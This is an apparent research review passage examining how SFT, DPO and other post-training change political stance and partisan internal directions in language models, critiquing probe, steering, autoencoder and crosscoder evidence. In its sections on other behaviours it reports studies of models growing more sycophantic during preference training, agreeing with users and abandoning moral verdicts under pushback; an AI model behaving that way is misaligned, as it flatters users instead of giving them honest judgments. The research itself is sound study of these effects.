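The likely reason for the small changes is that the preferred and rejected responses usually take similar stances and differ in length, tone or style. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's score for a response is the sum of a stance part and a style part. If both responses have the same stance part s, and their style parts are a and b, the difference between the scores is

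(s + a) − (s + b) = a − b

The stance part cancels. Training that widens this difference changes the style and puts no direct pressure on the stance.

### When preferred responses take sides

To test this explanation, the researchers had Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They ran each algorithm twice, once with the supporting responses labeled as preferred and once with the opposing ones. The table gives the drift magnitudes on immigration for Llama 3 3B when training starts from the WildChat SFT model.

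| Method | Preferred stance | Change in support | Change in neutral | Change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Support | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| PPO | Oppose | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| DPO | Support | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| DPO | Oppose | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | Support | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| SimPO | Oppose | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

The main text of *Value Drifts* reports 0.46 as a figure for support, but the full results show that it is the rise in opposition. The main text also gives a drift time of 0.34 for SimPO's 0.15 rise in support, but the full results give 1.00.

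DPO thus undid much of the neutrality that SFT had produced, shifting stance in either direction. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. They attribute SimPO's modest effect to its margin, since the training signal fades once the preferred response is far enough ahead, but changing the size of the margin made little difference.

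They also argue that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already favours and only partly shifts the model towards others. Their results on other topics don't support this as a general rule. When the preferred responses opposed abortion, the probability of opposition rose by 0.90, so it must have gone from 0.10 or below to 0.90 or above, close to a complete reversal. On six of the eleven topics, DPO raised opposition more when the preferred responses were opposed than it raised support when they were supportive.

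The ranking of the three algorithms is also uncertain. The researchers used recommended settings for each, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of PPO or SimPO, so some of DPO's larger effect may come from larger updates. PPO was also far less stable in models that began with Alpaca, raising opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. But the tables for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B contain identical drift magnitudes on every topic. At least one table presumably contains a copying error, so it is unclear which model these figures describe.

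### SFT is not always the decisive stage

Evidence about other behaviours is mixed. In 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models closely matched the production models on a range of safety tests, which suggests that later training had little effect on the behaviours tested. The researchers caution against extending this finding to other model families.

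In Olmo 3, however, two behaviours changed mainly at the DPO stage. One was a preference for harmless options, which *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked across the training stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct. The preference stayed flat from the base model through SFT and jumped at DPO. It did not appear in the related Think model, whose preference pairs were ranked by the quality of reasoning instead of the assistant's conduct. This fits the account in *Value Drifts* that the effect of preference optimization depends on how the paired responses differ.

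*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of agreeing with users more than doubled during DPO. Many of the preference pairs compared a large model's response with a much smaller model's, and these pairs produced more agreement than pairs judged by GPT-4.1. A dataset can therefore change a behaviour even when nobody designed its pairs to differ in that behaviour. DPO could perhaps introduce a political lean in the same way, if the larger model leans further than the smaller one.

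Averages can also hide changes on individual questions. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured how readily models abandon a moral verdict when a user pushes back, using 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. Post-training often changed the average only modestly, but it largely determined which questions a model gave way on. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, after allowing for how the model answered without pressure, knowing the SFT checkpoint's pattern removed 53 percent of the error in predicting the final pattern, and knowing the DPO checkpoint's pattern removed 92 percent. Bhatia and colleagues average across 50 questions per topic, so a drift near zero in their results could likewise come from opposite movements that cancel out.

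Some biases are largely in place before post-training starts. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models assign a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. In Olmo 2 1B, this bias rose most sharply in the first 7 percent of pretraining and then stayed fairly stable through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Post-training may have more effect on answers to questions, which Bhatia and colleagues measured, than on sentence probabilities.

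### What changes inside the network

The stance results above don't show what happened to political representations. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared how training methods change models internally, but they studied non-political concepts and did not include a base model. They further trained four instruction-tuned models (Qwen 3 1.7B, Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B) on mathematics or programming, using either SFT or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer.

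The seven concepts were refusal, sycophancy, stereotyping, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. For each, the researchers collected activations on contrasting examples, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic continuations, and averaged each group. They then compared the distance between the two averages, μ₊ and μ₋, before and after training:

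ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before

A ratio below 1 means the groups have moved closer together. SFT moved them closer on several concepts, notably refusal and power-seeking, while stereotyping and coordination stayed comparatively stable. RLVR largely preserved the distances. Behaviour also changed more after SFT than after RLVR, with average absolute changes of 4.96 and 1.53 percentage points. Across checkpoints, the correlation between internal and behavioural change ranged in size from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking.

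Part of the difference between SFT and RLVR comes from how much each restricts changes from the original model. The RLVR runs penalised such changes and used a lower learning rate. When Elcock and colleagues added a similar penalty to SFT, behaviour changed less, and the refusal ratio for Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics recovered from 0.87 with a weak penalty to 0.92 with stronger ones.

The ratio is a limited measure of separability because it ignores the spread within each group. Suppose two group averages are 10 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 2, so the gap is 5 standard deviations. If training reduces the gap to 8.7 and the standard deviation to 1.5, the ratio is 0.87, but the groups are easier to tell apart because the gap is now 5.8 standard deviations. The ratio also stays at 1 if the vector between the averages rotates without changing length.

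AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, come closer to the experiment needed for political stance. They asked Olmo 2 32B whether social-media claims were true and varied only the job of the person posting. They measured a direction separating lower-status from higher-status jobs, and then steered along it, at the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints.

A probe could identify the job almost perfectly at every stage. The direction did not grow, but its effect on the answer reversed. Pushing the base model's deep layers towards lower status made "true" slightly more likely, but after SFT the same push made "false" slightly more likely. DPO and the final stage strengthened this new effect. The total change in behaviour was under one percentage point, but it recurred on new claims with predictions fixed in advance.

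In the earlier two-number model, this looks like a change in the readout weight on x, from slightly positive to slightly negative. But the direction also rotated by roughly 40 to 46 degrees from the base direction in the deep layers (cosine 0.69 to 0.76), and it no longer tended to point away from the model's direction for falsehood. Pushing the tuned model along the base model's direction would help separate the effect of this rotation from a change in the later layers.

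AlDahoul and Zaki also ran a small political test, which measured only the models' behaviour. They labelled the posters of 552 politically neutral claims "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican". Training moved Llama 3.1 70B and Tülu 3 70B, two assistants built on the same base model, towards greater doubt of Republicans relative to Democrats. It moved Olmo 2 32B the other way. The test measures trust in partisan speakers, which may have little to do with a model's own political stance.

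### Joining the two kinds of evidence

No published study appears to have run political probes on every intermediate checkpoint of an open model while also measuring its stance. Such a study could use Tam's partisan probe for Llama 3.1 8B and the public SFT and DPO checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, which starts from the same base model. Comparing those checkpoints would show which stage mattered, but researchers would also need checkpoints from early in SFT, since most of the WildChat effect appeared within the first tenth of training.

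At each checkpoint, researchers would need to apply the base model's probe, fit a new one and steer the model along both probes' directions. A newly fitted probe alone is not enough. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the accuracy of a non-political probe on Olmo 2 7B rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off, but this did not establish which stage had formed the representation. The study would also need to test irrelevant attributes for comparison. AlDahoul and Zaki found that training changed a model's reaction to an emoji showing the poster's favourite colour as much as its reaction to the poster's job.

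Versions of one base model tuned on WildChat and Alpaca would be a particularly useful pair to compare, because their answers on immigration diverge early. If a stance probe fitted to the base model gave the same readings in both, the WildChat model's neutrality would probably come from a weaker readout or an added tendency to decline to answer, and steering could help distinguish the two. If the readings fell only in the WildChat model, and a newly fitted probe confirmed the fall, SFT would have reduced the activity of the stance direction itself.

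## What happened to the partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B?

Tam appears to be the only researcher who has measured the same partisan direction in both the base and tuned versions of a model. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) found a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and changed the model's answers by steering along it. Tam then measured the base model along the same direction in *The Neutral Mask*, and concluded that tuning had left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the model's output.

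The tuned model clearly still represents partisanship. It is less clear that tuning disconnected anything, because the two models may have received their prompts in different formats, and because steering did change the tuned model's stance in the earlier experiments.

### Earlier research on tuned models

Most earlier searches for political directions used only tuned models. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three tuned models (Llama 2 7B chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and Vicuna 7B) to write a statement as each of 552 US politicians. They fitted linear probes to the activations of single attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which places lawmakers on a liberal-conservative scale according to their votes. For politicians the probes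 had not seen, predictions from the best heads had rank correlations of about 0.85 with the actual scores. Steering those heads made the models' writing more liberal or more conservative.

Every prompt contained the politician's name, so the probes may have picked up information stored in the model about a famous person rather than how liberals and conservatives write. The probes also predicted the slant of news outlets, but those prompts named the outlet too.

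Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, applied the method to three tuned models: Llama 2 7B chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The paper describes the influence of pretraining and alignment on this political geometry as unresolved. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) compared political SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the tuned Gemma 2 9B. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) includes a base model, Mistral 7B v0.1, but its other model is DeepSeek's 7B chat model. The two models come from different developers, so a difference between them could have many causes besides tuning.

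### Finding the direction

For *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam trained probes on partisan writing instead of politicians' names, using the congressional tweets from 2016 to 2023 described earlier. Tam ran each tweet through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, saved every layer's activation at the tweet's last token, and fitted a probe in each layer to predict the author's party.

The usual measure of such a probe is its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes reached only 0.53 to 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and improved little after that. At layer 18 the AUC was 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation, where the probe scores only tweets left out of its training. Tam chose this layer for steering because the direction was stable there and enough later layers remained to process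 the change.

When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4 percent of the time. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, but a gap this large suggests that the activations contain more partisan information than is evident from the model's answers. Some of the probe's success may come from recognizing individual writers. Each member of Congress contributed many tweets, and Tam does not report keeping each member's tweets together in either the training set or the test set.

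A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one. At layer 18, that direction had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes the gap to mean that partisanship occupies more than one dimension.

The gap could also arise if the trained probe cancels variation that has nothing to do with party. Suppose one number in the activation holds p + n, where p is the partisan signal and n is unrelated variation, such as the tweet's topic. A second number holds n alone. Its average is the same for both parties, so the difference between the averages ignores it. A trained probe can subtract it:

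(p + n) − n = p

The result is the partisan signal by itself. But n cancels only if it appears in equal amounts in both places, which may not be true in another model.

### Steering the tuned model

Tam then steered the Instruct model on 150 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences on contested issues, by adding a vector along the partisan direction that was 15 to 30 percent as long as the activation. For a sentence about raising the minimum wage to $15, steering left produced a claim that low-paid workers would earn more, attributed to the Economic Policy Institute, while steering right produced a claim that the increase would cost the average family $1,200 a year, attributed to the Cato Institute. In other cases, the output's tone changed but its position did not, or the output included made-up quotations from real politicians.

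The pushes did not always shift the model's answers in the expected direction. The model argued against repealing Obamacare whether it was pushed left or right. When pushed left on enlarging the Supreme Court, it warned that the idea was a threat to democracy and attributed the warning to Barack Obama. Tam describes the overall changes as systematic but does not count how many of the 150 prompts led the model to change its stance when pushed.

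Tam also removed the component along the partisan direction. The model then wrote a blandly biographical sentence about Bernie Sanders, but its sentence about Medicare for All was still against the policy. Tam suggests that the partisan lean may be spread across the model's weights, that partisanship may need several directions, or that later layers may rebuild the signal. Under any of these explanations, the direction is only one source of partisan text, so a change along it might not be enough to explain why a tuned model is neutral.

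### Narrower scores after tuning

For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave both models 84 prompts on political issues, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. Tam then scored the layer 18 activations with the probe from the Instruct model.

| Partisan score over 84 prompts | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
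| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

Instruction tuning also changed the text the model wrote. The base model's highest score came from "The Heritage Foundation promotes", which it continued in the conservative think tank's voice. Its lowest came from "The ACLU fights for", which it continued using "we", as if the civil liberties group were writing. The Instruct model described both organizations from the outside and listed their positions. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) supports this behavioural finding. It reports that tuned models in three families gave neutral answers more often than their base versions, and that Llama's rate rose from 0 to 11.4 percent.

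The range depends on two prompts, so it could exaggerate the compression. The standard deviation is less sensitive to extreme values, although the prompts on the Heritage Foundation, the ACLU and abortion access (−0.486) together account for about 44 percent of the base model's variance. The other 81 prompts have a standard deviation of about 0.18, calculated from the published mean and standard deviation. That is about two and a half times the Instruct model's standard deviation on all 84 prompts, so a few extreme cases did not create the compression.

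The scores are harder to interpret. Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 on this scale and Republican tweets 0.080, with standard deviations of 0.073 and 0.097. The base model's score on the Heritage Foundation prompt is about 12 standard deviations above the Republican average, and its score on the ACLU prompt is more than five below the Democratic average. Almost none of the tweets used to train the probe had scores this extreme, so a score of 1.2 may not indicate more partisanship than a score of 0.3.

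The Instruct model's scores have the same problem. Their average, 0.169, is further to the right than the average Republican tweet's score, yet Tam found the model's answers neutral. The scores cluster around a point with no obvious political meaning. Their mean is further from zero than the base model's, although Tam describes them as pulled towards the centre.

Applying a tuned model's probe to a base model creates a further difficulty, which the example with p and n can show. Let p vary between −0.1 and 0.1, and n between −1 and 1. In the tuned model, the probe subtracts all of n, so scores cover a range of 0.2. Suppose that in the base model the second number holds only half of n. The same probe then gives

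(p + n) − n/2 = p + n/2

and the scores run from −0.6 to 0.6, a range of 1.2. The spread is six times as wide even though the partisan signal is the same in both models.

The real scores are unlikely to be just leftover variation of this kind. On the three prompts with extreme scores, the base model's text leaned the way the score implied. Tam sees a strong correlation between the scores and the text, but acknowledges that only a probe trained on the base model could show whether the base model's scores are partisan.

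### The format of the prompts

Neither paper states whether the prompts included the chat template, and *The Neutral Mask* does not state which token's activation Tam scored. The sample outputs offer some clues. The table shows continuations of "Medicare for All would" under five conditions. The unsteered outputs come from *The Neutral Mask* and the others from *The Amplifying Mirror*.

| Model and intervention | Continuation |
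|---|---|
| Base, none | It would be a disaster for the American people |
| Instruct, none | A fresh sentence that defines the proposal |
| Instruct, partisan component removed | "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy" |
| Instruct, pushed left | It would give every American comprehensive coverage |
| Instruct, pushed right | "be a nightmare for taxpayers" |

The unsteered Instruct model began a new reply, as an assistant would. In the other three Instruct runs, the model continued the sentence from where the prompt stopped. Some of those runs read like web pages. When Tam asked what the American Dream means today, the output resembled a book blurb with the model steered left and a podcast description with it steered right.

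The most likely explanation is that Tam used the chat template for the Instruct model in *The Neutral Mask* and plain text in *The Amplifying Mirror*. With the partisan component removed, the model attacked Medicare for All, although the removal should, if anything, make a neutral model more neutral. The attack is easier to understand if the model never received the markers that prompt it to reply as an assistant. This is still an inference, because steering itself could have pushed the model out of its usual style.

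A difference in format could also narrow the scores. Suppose Tam took the activation at the last token of the input, as with the tweets. In plain text, the last token is a word such as "is", "be" or "for", which varies between prompts. In a chat template, it is the same marker every time. If the score is the sum of a part t that depends on the last token and an independent part c that depends on the political content, then in plain text

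variance of score = variance of t + variance of c

With the template, t is constant, so the scores vary only with c. They bunch together even if tuning has not changed c.

The steak prompt is weak evidence against a large effect of this kind, because its scores in the two models were almost the same and one might expect a change of format to move them apart. But a single prompt is little evidence about the spread of the other 83.

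How similar a base model and its tuned version look can depend on the input. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. On ordinary web text, their activations had a similar structure at every depth, but on prompts that test instruction following, the similarity was much lower in the later layers.

### Silent policy features

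In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam next used a sparse autoencoder to look for political content at layer 18. Tam ranked the autoencoder's features by how much they helped predict party, then read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the top features. Five features had recognizable political content. For example, feature 9036 was active on Republican attacks on President Biden, and feature 19268 was active on Democratic advocacy for progressive legislation.

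On the 84 prompts, these five features were occasionally active in the base model and never in the Instruct model. Across all the prompts, 244 distinct features were active in the Instruct model, compared with 706 in the base model.

Tuning probably did not switch the policy features off, because Tam seems to have found them in the Instruct model. *The Neutral Mask* does not state which model's activations trained its autoencoder, but *The Amplifying Mirror* describes training autoencoders on the Instruct model's activations, and the same five features appear there under the same numbers. Feature numbers are arbitrary, so two separately trained autoencoders would almost never agree on all five. If Tam reused the earlier autoencoder, the features are called "policy features" because partisan tweets activate them in the tuned model.

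Tuning may still have changed when the features are active. A tuned model could represent partisanship when it reads a partisan tweet but not when it prepares its own answer to a policy question. Of the three candidate explanations, this would be lower activity along existing directions, limited to one kind of prompt.

The 84 prompts activate 706 different features in the base model and 244 in the Instruct model. At most 64 features are active on each prompt. If every prompt reaches that limit, each of these features is active on an average of about 8 prompts in the base model and 22 in the Instruct model. The drop in the number of features has several possible causes. Tuning might have made the model treat different subjects more uniformly. A chat marker at the end of every prompt would have the same effect. And if the dictionary came from the Instruct model, it may fit the base model's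 activations poorly and spread them over many unsuitable features.

The feature names are also uncertain. Tam associates feature 9036 with attacks on Biden in one paper and with rhetoric about the tax authorities, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy in the other. Feature 19268 is "progressive advocacy" in one and voting rights in the other. These descriptions are compatible, but they come from reading a small number of tweets. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) argues that a label based on a feature's top examples can describe when the feature is active without identifying its effect on the output. Steering the feature is a better test of that effect.

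### Why neutral answers score as Republican

The Instruct model's average score of 0.169 needs an explanation, since its answers did not favour Republicans. Tam used the autoencoder to split the score into a constant from the autoencoder's bias, a contribution from the active features, and the reconstruction error:

0.169 = 0.114 + 0.041 + 0.014

On a typical prompt, the features nearly cancel out: about 34 push towards the Republican side by a total of 0.232, and about 30 push the other way by 0.191. The largest contributor to the remaining 0.041 is feature 32143, which adds about 0.03. Among its top tweets, 18 were Republican and 2 Democratic. Their subjects ranged from border security to civil rights, but they had numbered points, cited statistics and a formal tone in common. Tam concludes that tuning promotes this register, and that the register scores as Republican only because Republicans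 in Congress used it more often in the tweets.

This is a plausible explanation for the 0.03, but a simpler one also fits. The feature may respond to the start of an assistant's reply or to a marker in the template, which would explain why its activity stayed between 0.9 and 1.6 on prompts about very different topics.

The larger part of the offset, 0.114, remains unexplained. Tam attributes it to where congressional tweets fall along the partisan axis, but the two parties' tweets average −0.086 and 0.080, so the average of all the tweets cannot be 0.114, whatever the mix of parties. An autoencoder's bias need not match the average of the data.

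The base model's scores on the same prompts average 0.101, so tuning may not be responsible for most of the offset. Half-finished sentences may score higher than tweets on this probe regardless of their political content.

The published figures for feature 32143 also disagree with each other. The text gives its alignment with the probe's direction as 0.027. In the steering results, however, a push of 6 along this feature raises the partisan score by 0.44, which implies an alignment of

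0.44 / 6 ≈ 0.073

Part of the discrepancy may come from the length of the probe's vector. A push of 6 along the full probe direction raises the score by 12, whereas a vector of length 1 would raise it by 6. The vector's length would therefore be 2 if Tam rescaled it before adding it, or about 1.4 (the square root of 2) if Tam did not. Neither length explains a ratio of 2.7, so the scale of the autoencoder's directions may also have differed between the two calculations. Until the scales are clear, readers cannot safely compare the score changes under steering with the prompt scores.

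### Steering both models

The claim that tuning disconnected partisanship from output depends mainly on a steering test. Tam pushed both models at layer 18 along six directions: two policy features, three features of style or register, and the full probe direction. There were five strengths (−6, −3, 0, 3 and 6) and 12 prompts, which makes 6 × 5 × 12 = 360 outputs from each model. This is how each model continued "DEI programs in the federal government are", a prompt about diversity, equity and inclusion:

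| Push | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| None | "not only a good idea, they are the law" | Describes what the programs are designed to promote |
| +6 along feature 9036 (attacks on Biden) | Calls the programs "a joke" that is really about race | Describes them, and mentions a workplace that respects all employees' differences |
| +6 along feature 19268 (progressive advocacy) | "not only a moral imperative, but also a strategic necessity" | Describes them, and mentions "historical and systemic barriers" facing marginalized groups |

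The first policy feature reversed the base model's stance, but the Instruct model's text stayed descriptive. Tam reports that across the prompts, the base model's political text shifted in the direction it was pushed, while the Instruct model's stayed balanced. Neither model's advice on steak, a non-political topic, changed much.

The contrast on feature 9036 is striking, but it is the only such reversal in the published examples. Before the progressive push, the base model already favoured DEI programs and described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege", words it used again after the push. In both cases the steered text was more detailed or emphatic but took the same side. Tam does not report how many of the 360 outputs changed stance in either model, or any ratings of the texts by people who did not know which push had produced them.

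Tam notes a subtle change in the framing of the Instruct model's answers between the two policy features, and the mention of systemic barriers leans progressive. This is only one example and could be chance. If the pattern recurred, it would mean that the signal still reached the output but had become too weak to change the model's stance.

The partisan scores moved by the same amount in both models, but this doesn't support Tam's further conclusion that tuning left the representation responsive and broke a later link. Tam calculated the scores at the layer where the push occurred, where arithmetic guarantees equal movement. Scores from a later layer would be informative because they could differ between the models.

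### Weakened or severed?

In the two-number model from earlier, a weak connection can look like a missing one. If tuning removed the connection, the readout weight is 0 and no push along the stance direction changes the output. If tuning reduced the weight from 1 to 0.1, a push of 1 changes the output by only 0.1, which someone reading a single paragraph might miss, but a push of 10 changes it by 1.

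Tam's earlier experiments changed the Instruct model's stance by steering at the same layer, so some path from the geometry to the output must have survived tuning. *The Neutral Mask* acknowledges this and describes the model's neutrality as both real and fragile. But if the geometry can still produce partisan text, "severed" is too strong a word for what tuning did.

The examples in which the Instruct model resisted the push all involve single features, whereas the earlier experiments used the full probe direction. At strength 6, feature 9036 moves the partisan score by 1.46 and the full direction moves it by 12, about eight times as far. The later experiment included the full direction as a control, but Tam shows no text from those runs, which would have been the closest comparison with the earlier results.

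The papers do not give the typical length of an activation at layer 18, so we cannot tell whether the earlier pushes were also longer than the later ones. The earlier pushes were 15 to 30 percent of the activation's length, while the later ones, along single features, had lengths of 3 and 6. If a typical activation has length 40, the earlier pushes were 6 to 12 units long. If it has length 10, they were 1.5 to 3 units long, which is no longer than the later ones.

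The chat template may also account for much of the Instruct model's resistance, if the model continued plain text in the earlier experiments and answered as an assistant in the later one. In that case, tuning would block the path from partisanship to text only when a chat marker appears.

Zhang provides some independent evidence that the path survives. Zhang pushed several attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct along political directions while the model played a conservative voter. Liberal pushes made it choose Biden more often, and conservative pushes made it choose Trump more often. When the model played a liberal voter, it overwhelmingly chose Biden regardless of the push. The prompts supplied all of the answer except the candidate's name, so the model had no chance to give a balanced overview.

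Zhang's other results show that a direction can influence political output inconsistently, so the sign of an effect can be misleading. In another task, the same Llama model judged the political bias of statements. Zhang reports that liberal pushes made it label more statements liberal when they covered 8, 16, 64 or 96 heads (correlations of 0.43 to 0.94), but more statements conservative when they covered 32 (−0.55).

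### What remains of Tam's conclusion

Tam distinguishes functional neutrality, in which a model's answers are balanced, from structural neutrality, in which the model has no partisan structure to draw on. Tam argues that tuning gave Llama 3.1 8B only functional neutrality. The probe results come from the tuned model, so they are strong evidence that it contains partisan structure.

These results do not show that tuning preserved the partisan direction. It could only have done so if the direction already existed in the base model, and Tam trained no probe there. The best evidence that it did exist is the DEI example, in which a feature apparently found in the tuned model reversed the base model's stance. If the feature was found in the tuned model, tuning is unlikely to have created its direction from nothing, but one feature and one prompt are weak evidence.

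The compression and the steering test also point to different changes. If the scores do measure partisanship, their narrower range means that tuning reduced activity along the direction. That reduction would make the model's text more neutral even if the direction still influenced the output as strongly as before. Only the model's resistance to steering suggests that tuning disconnected the direction from the output. Both changes may have happened, but Tam's results do not show how much each contributed to the more neutral text.

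Tam acknowledges that the findings come from one model and may not hold for other architectures or training methods.

### Controls that would settle the matter

The most important missing experiment is to train a probe on the base model. Researchers could run the same tweets through that model, fit the probe to activations from the same token and layer, and then test each model's probe on both models.

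| Result on held-out tweets | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Each probe works well in both models | The direction existed before tuning and survived it |
| Each probe works well only in its own model | Tuning rotated or replaced the direction |
| No probe works well in the base model | Tuning created the direction, or made it much easier to read |

AUC alone would not reveal compression, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If tuning halved every score, the gap between the average scores of Republican and Democratic tweets would also halve, but the AUC would stay the same. Measuring that gap with the base model's probe would test for compression on text similar to the probe's training data, and it would not require a chat template. Splitting the tweets by author would prevent the probe from relying on individual writing styles.

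Matching the prompt format is harder because a base model may not understand chat markers. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when given them. The study used plain prompts for the base model and chat prompts for the tuned one, and acknowledges that its comparison therefore mixes the effects of tuning and format. It suggests giving the base model a few examples in a matching question-and-answer format.

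*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on a non-political behaviour and partly controls for differences in their prompts. The base model received plain text with altered phrasing, so the researchers added a run in which the tuned model received the altered phrasing inside its chat template. The wording then matched, but only the tuned model's prompt used a chat template.

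To test the partisan direction, researchers need to give the tuned model each sentence both as plain text and in the chat template. Comparing the base and tuned models on plain text would show the effect of tuning, and comparing the tuned model's results across the two formats would show the effect of the template. Researchers should always take the activation at the last word of the sentence, because markers that come after the sentence cannot affect it there.

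The steering test should also push both models by the same fraction of the activation's length. It should try several strengths, pushing both ways along the full probe direction and along single features. Pushes of equal length in random directions would show whether the base model is simply easier to disturb. Raters who do not know which condition produced a text could judge its stance, and next-word probabilities would reveal effects too small to change the text.

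*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* adds two requirements that apply here. A study should report the direction of an effect and how it varies with the strength of the push, and it should distinguish positions on concrete policies from partisan identity. Tam's probe learned to tell the parties apart, but the claims about neutrality mostly concern policies. Pushing a model along the probe's direction might make it sound more like a Republican without changing its position on healthcare.

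Removing the formal register from the tuned model would also test whether it offsets a surviving partisan signal. If it does, partisan text should return. Tam pushed the model against feature 32143 by 3 and 6 units, but the feature's average activity is only 1.2, so those pushes go well past removal, and Tam shows no text from them. Setting the feature to zero on the same prompts would be a cleaner test, although other features may carry the same register.

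## Does tuning create political features that the base model lacks?

No published comparison of a base model with its own tuned version appears to have found a new partisan feature. The most careful comparison found many features that seem specific to the tuned model, but the known examples concern things like refusals and the type of request. Researchers have found national-ideology features that one tuned model has and another lacks, but the two models come from different developers.

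### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder needs both models to read the same text. At each token, its encoder takes one activation from each model and produces a single list of feature activities, z₁, z₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Every feature has two decoder vectors, u for the base model and v for the tuned one, which the crosscoder uses to reconstruct the two activations:

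h(base) ≈ b + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + …

h(tuned) ≈ c + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

Here b and c are constants. The activities are the same in both lines, so any other difference between the models has to appear in the decoder vectors. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the tuned model, training has no reason to give it a long base vector. The relative decoder norm measures this:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖v‖ − ‖u‖) / max(‖v‖, ‖u‖))

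*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is at most 0.1.

Take a made-up crosscoder with two features and two-number activations.

| | Activity | Base vector u | Tuned vector v | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.5 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.5 |
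| Feature 2 | 1 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 2) | 0.975 |

The base reconstruction is 1.5 × (2, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.1) = (3, 0.1), and the tuned one is (3, 2). Feature 1 is shared and feature 2 is chat-only. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a variant for narrow fine-tuning, uses a simpler ratio that divides the length of one model's vector for a feature by the sum of both models' lengths. For feature 2, the tuned model's share is 2 / 2.1, or about 0.95.

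Neither measure depends on the direction of the vectors. A feature with u = (2, 0) and v = (0, 2) also has a Δ of 0.5, although its two vectors are perpendicular. To find out whether tuning rotated a political direction, a researcher therefore has to measure the angle between the vectors as well as compare their lengths.

### Why many "new" features are old

Early crosscoders kept most feature activities at zero with an L1 penalty. For each feature, this penalty is proportional to its activity times the combined length of its two vectors. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the penalty makes a feature shared by both models look as if it exists only in the chat model.

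In Complete Shrinkage, the penalty erases a weak base vector. Suppose a feature has an activity of 1 and really contributes 2 units to the tuned model and 0.5 to the base model. Its true Δ is 0.875, just below the chat-only range. If the penalty is simply the sum of the lengths, the best base length minimizes

(0.5 − ‖u‖)² + ‖u‖

and the minimum is at zero. The tuned length shrinks only from 2 to 1.5, so Δ rises to 1 and the feature seems to be absent from the base model.

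In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder uses separate base-only and chat-only features to describe a concept that both models share. A shared feature with an activity of 1 and two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that describe the same concept have a combined penalty of 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features with a cosine similarity of 1, meaning they pointed in exactly the same direction.

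To detect these errors, they take a supposedly chat-only feature's contribution to the tuned model and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations. They then divide this by the best-fitting multiple for the tuned model. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it equally. Applying the test to what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reveals Complete Shrinkage, because the missing base component remains in that error. Applying it to the reconstruction reveals Latent Decoupling, because other features reconstruct the base component.

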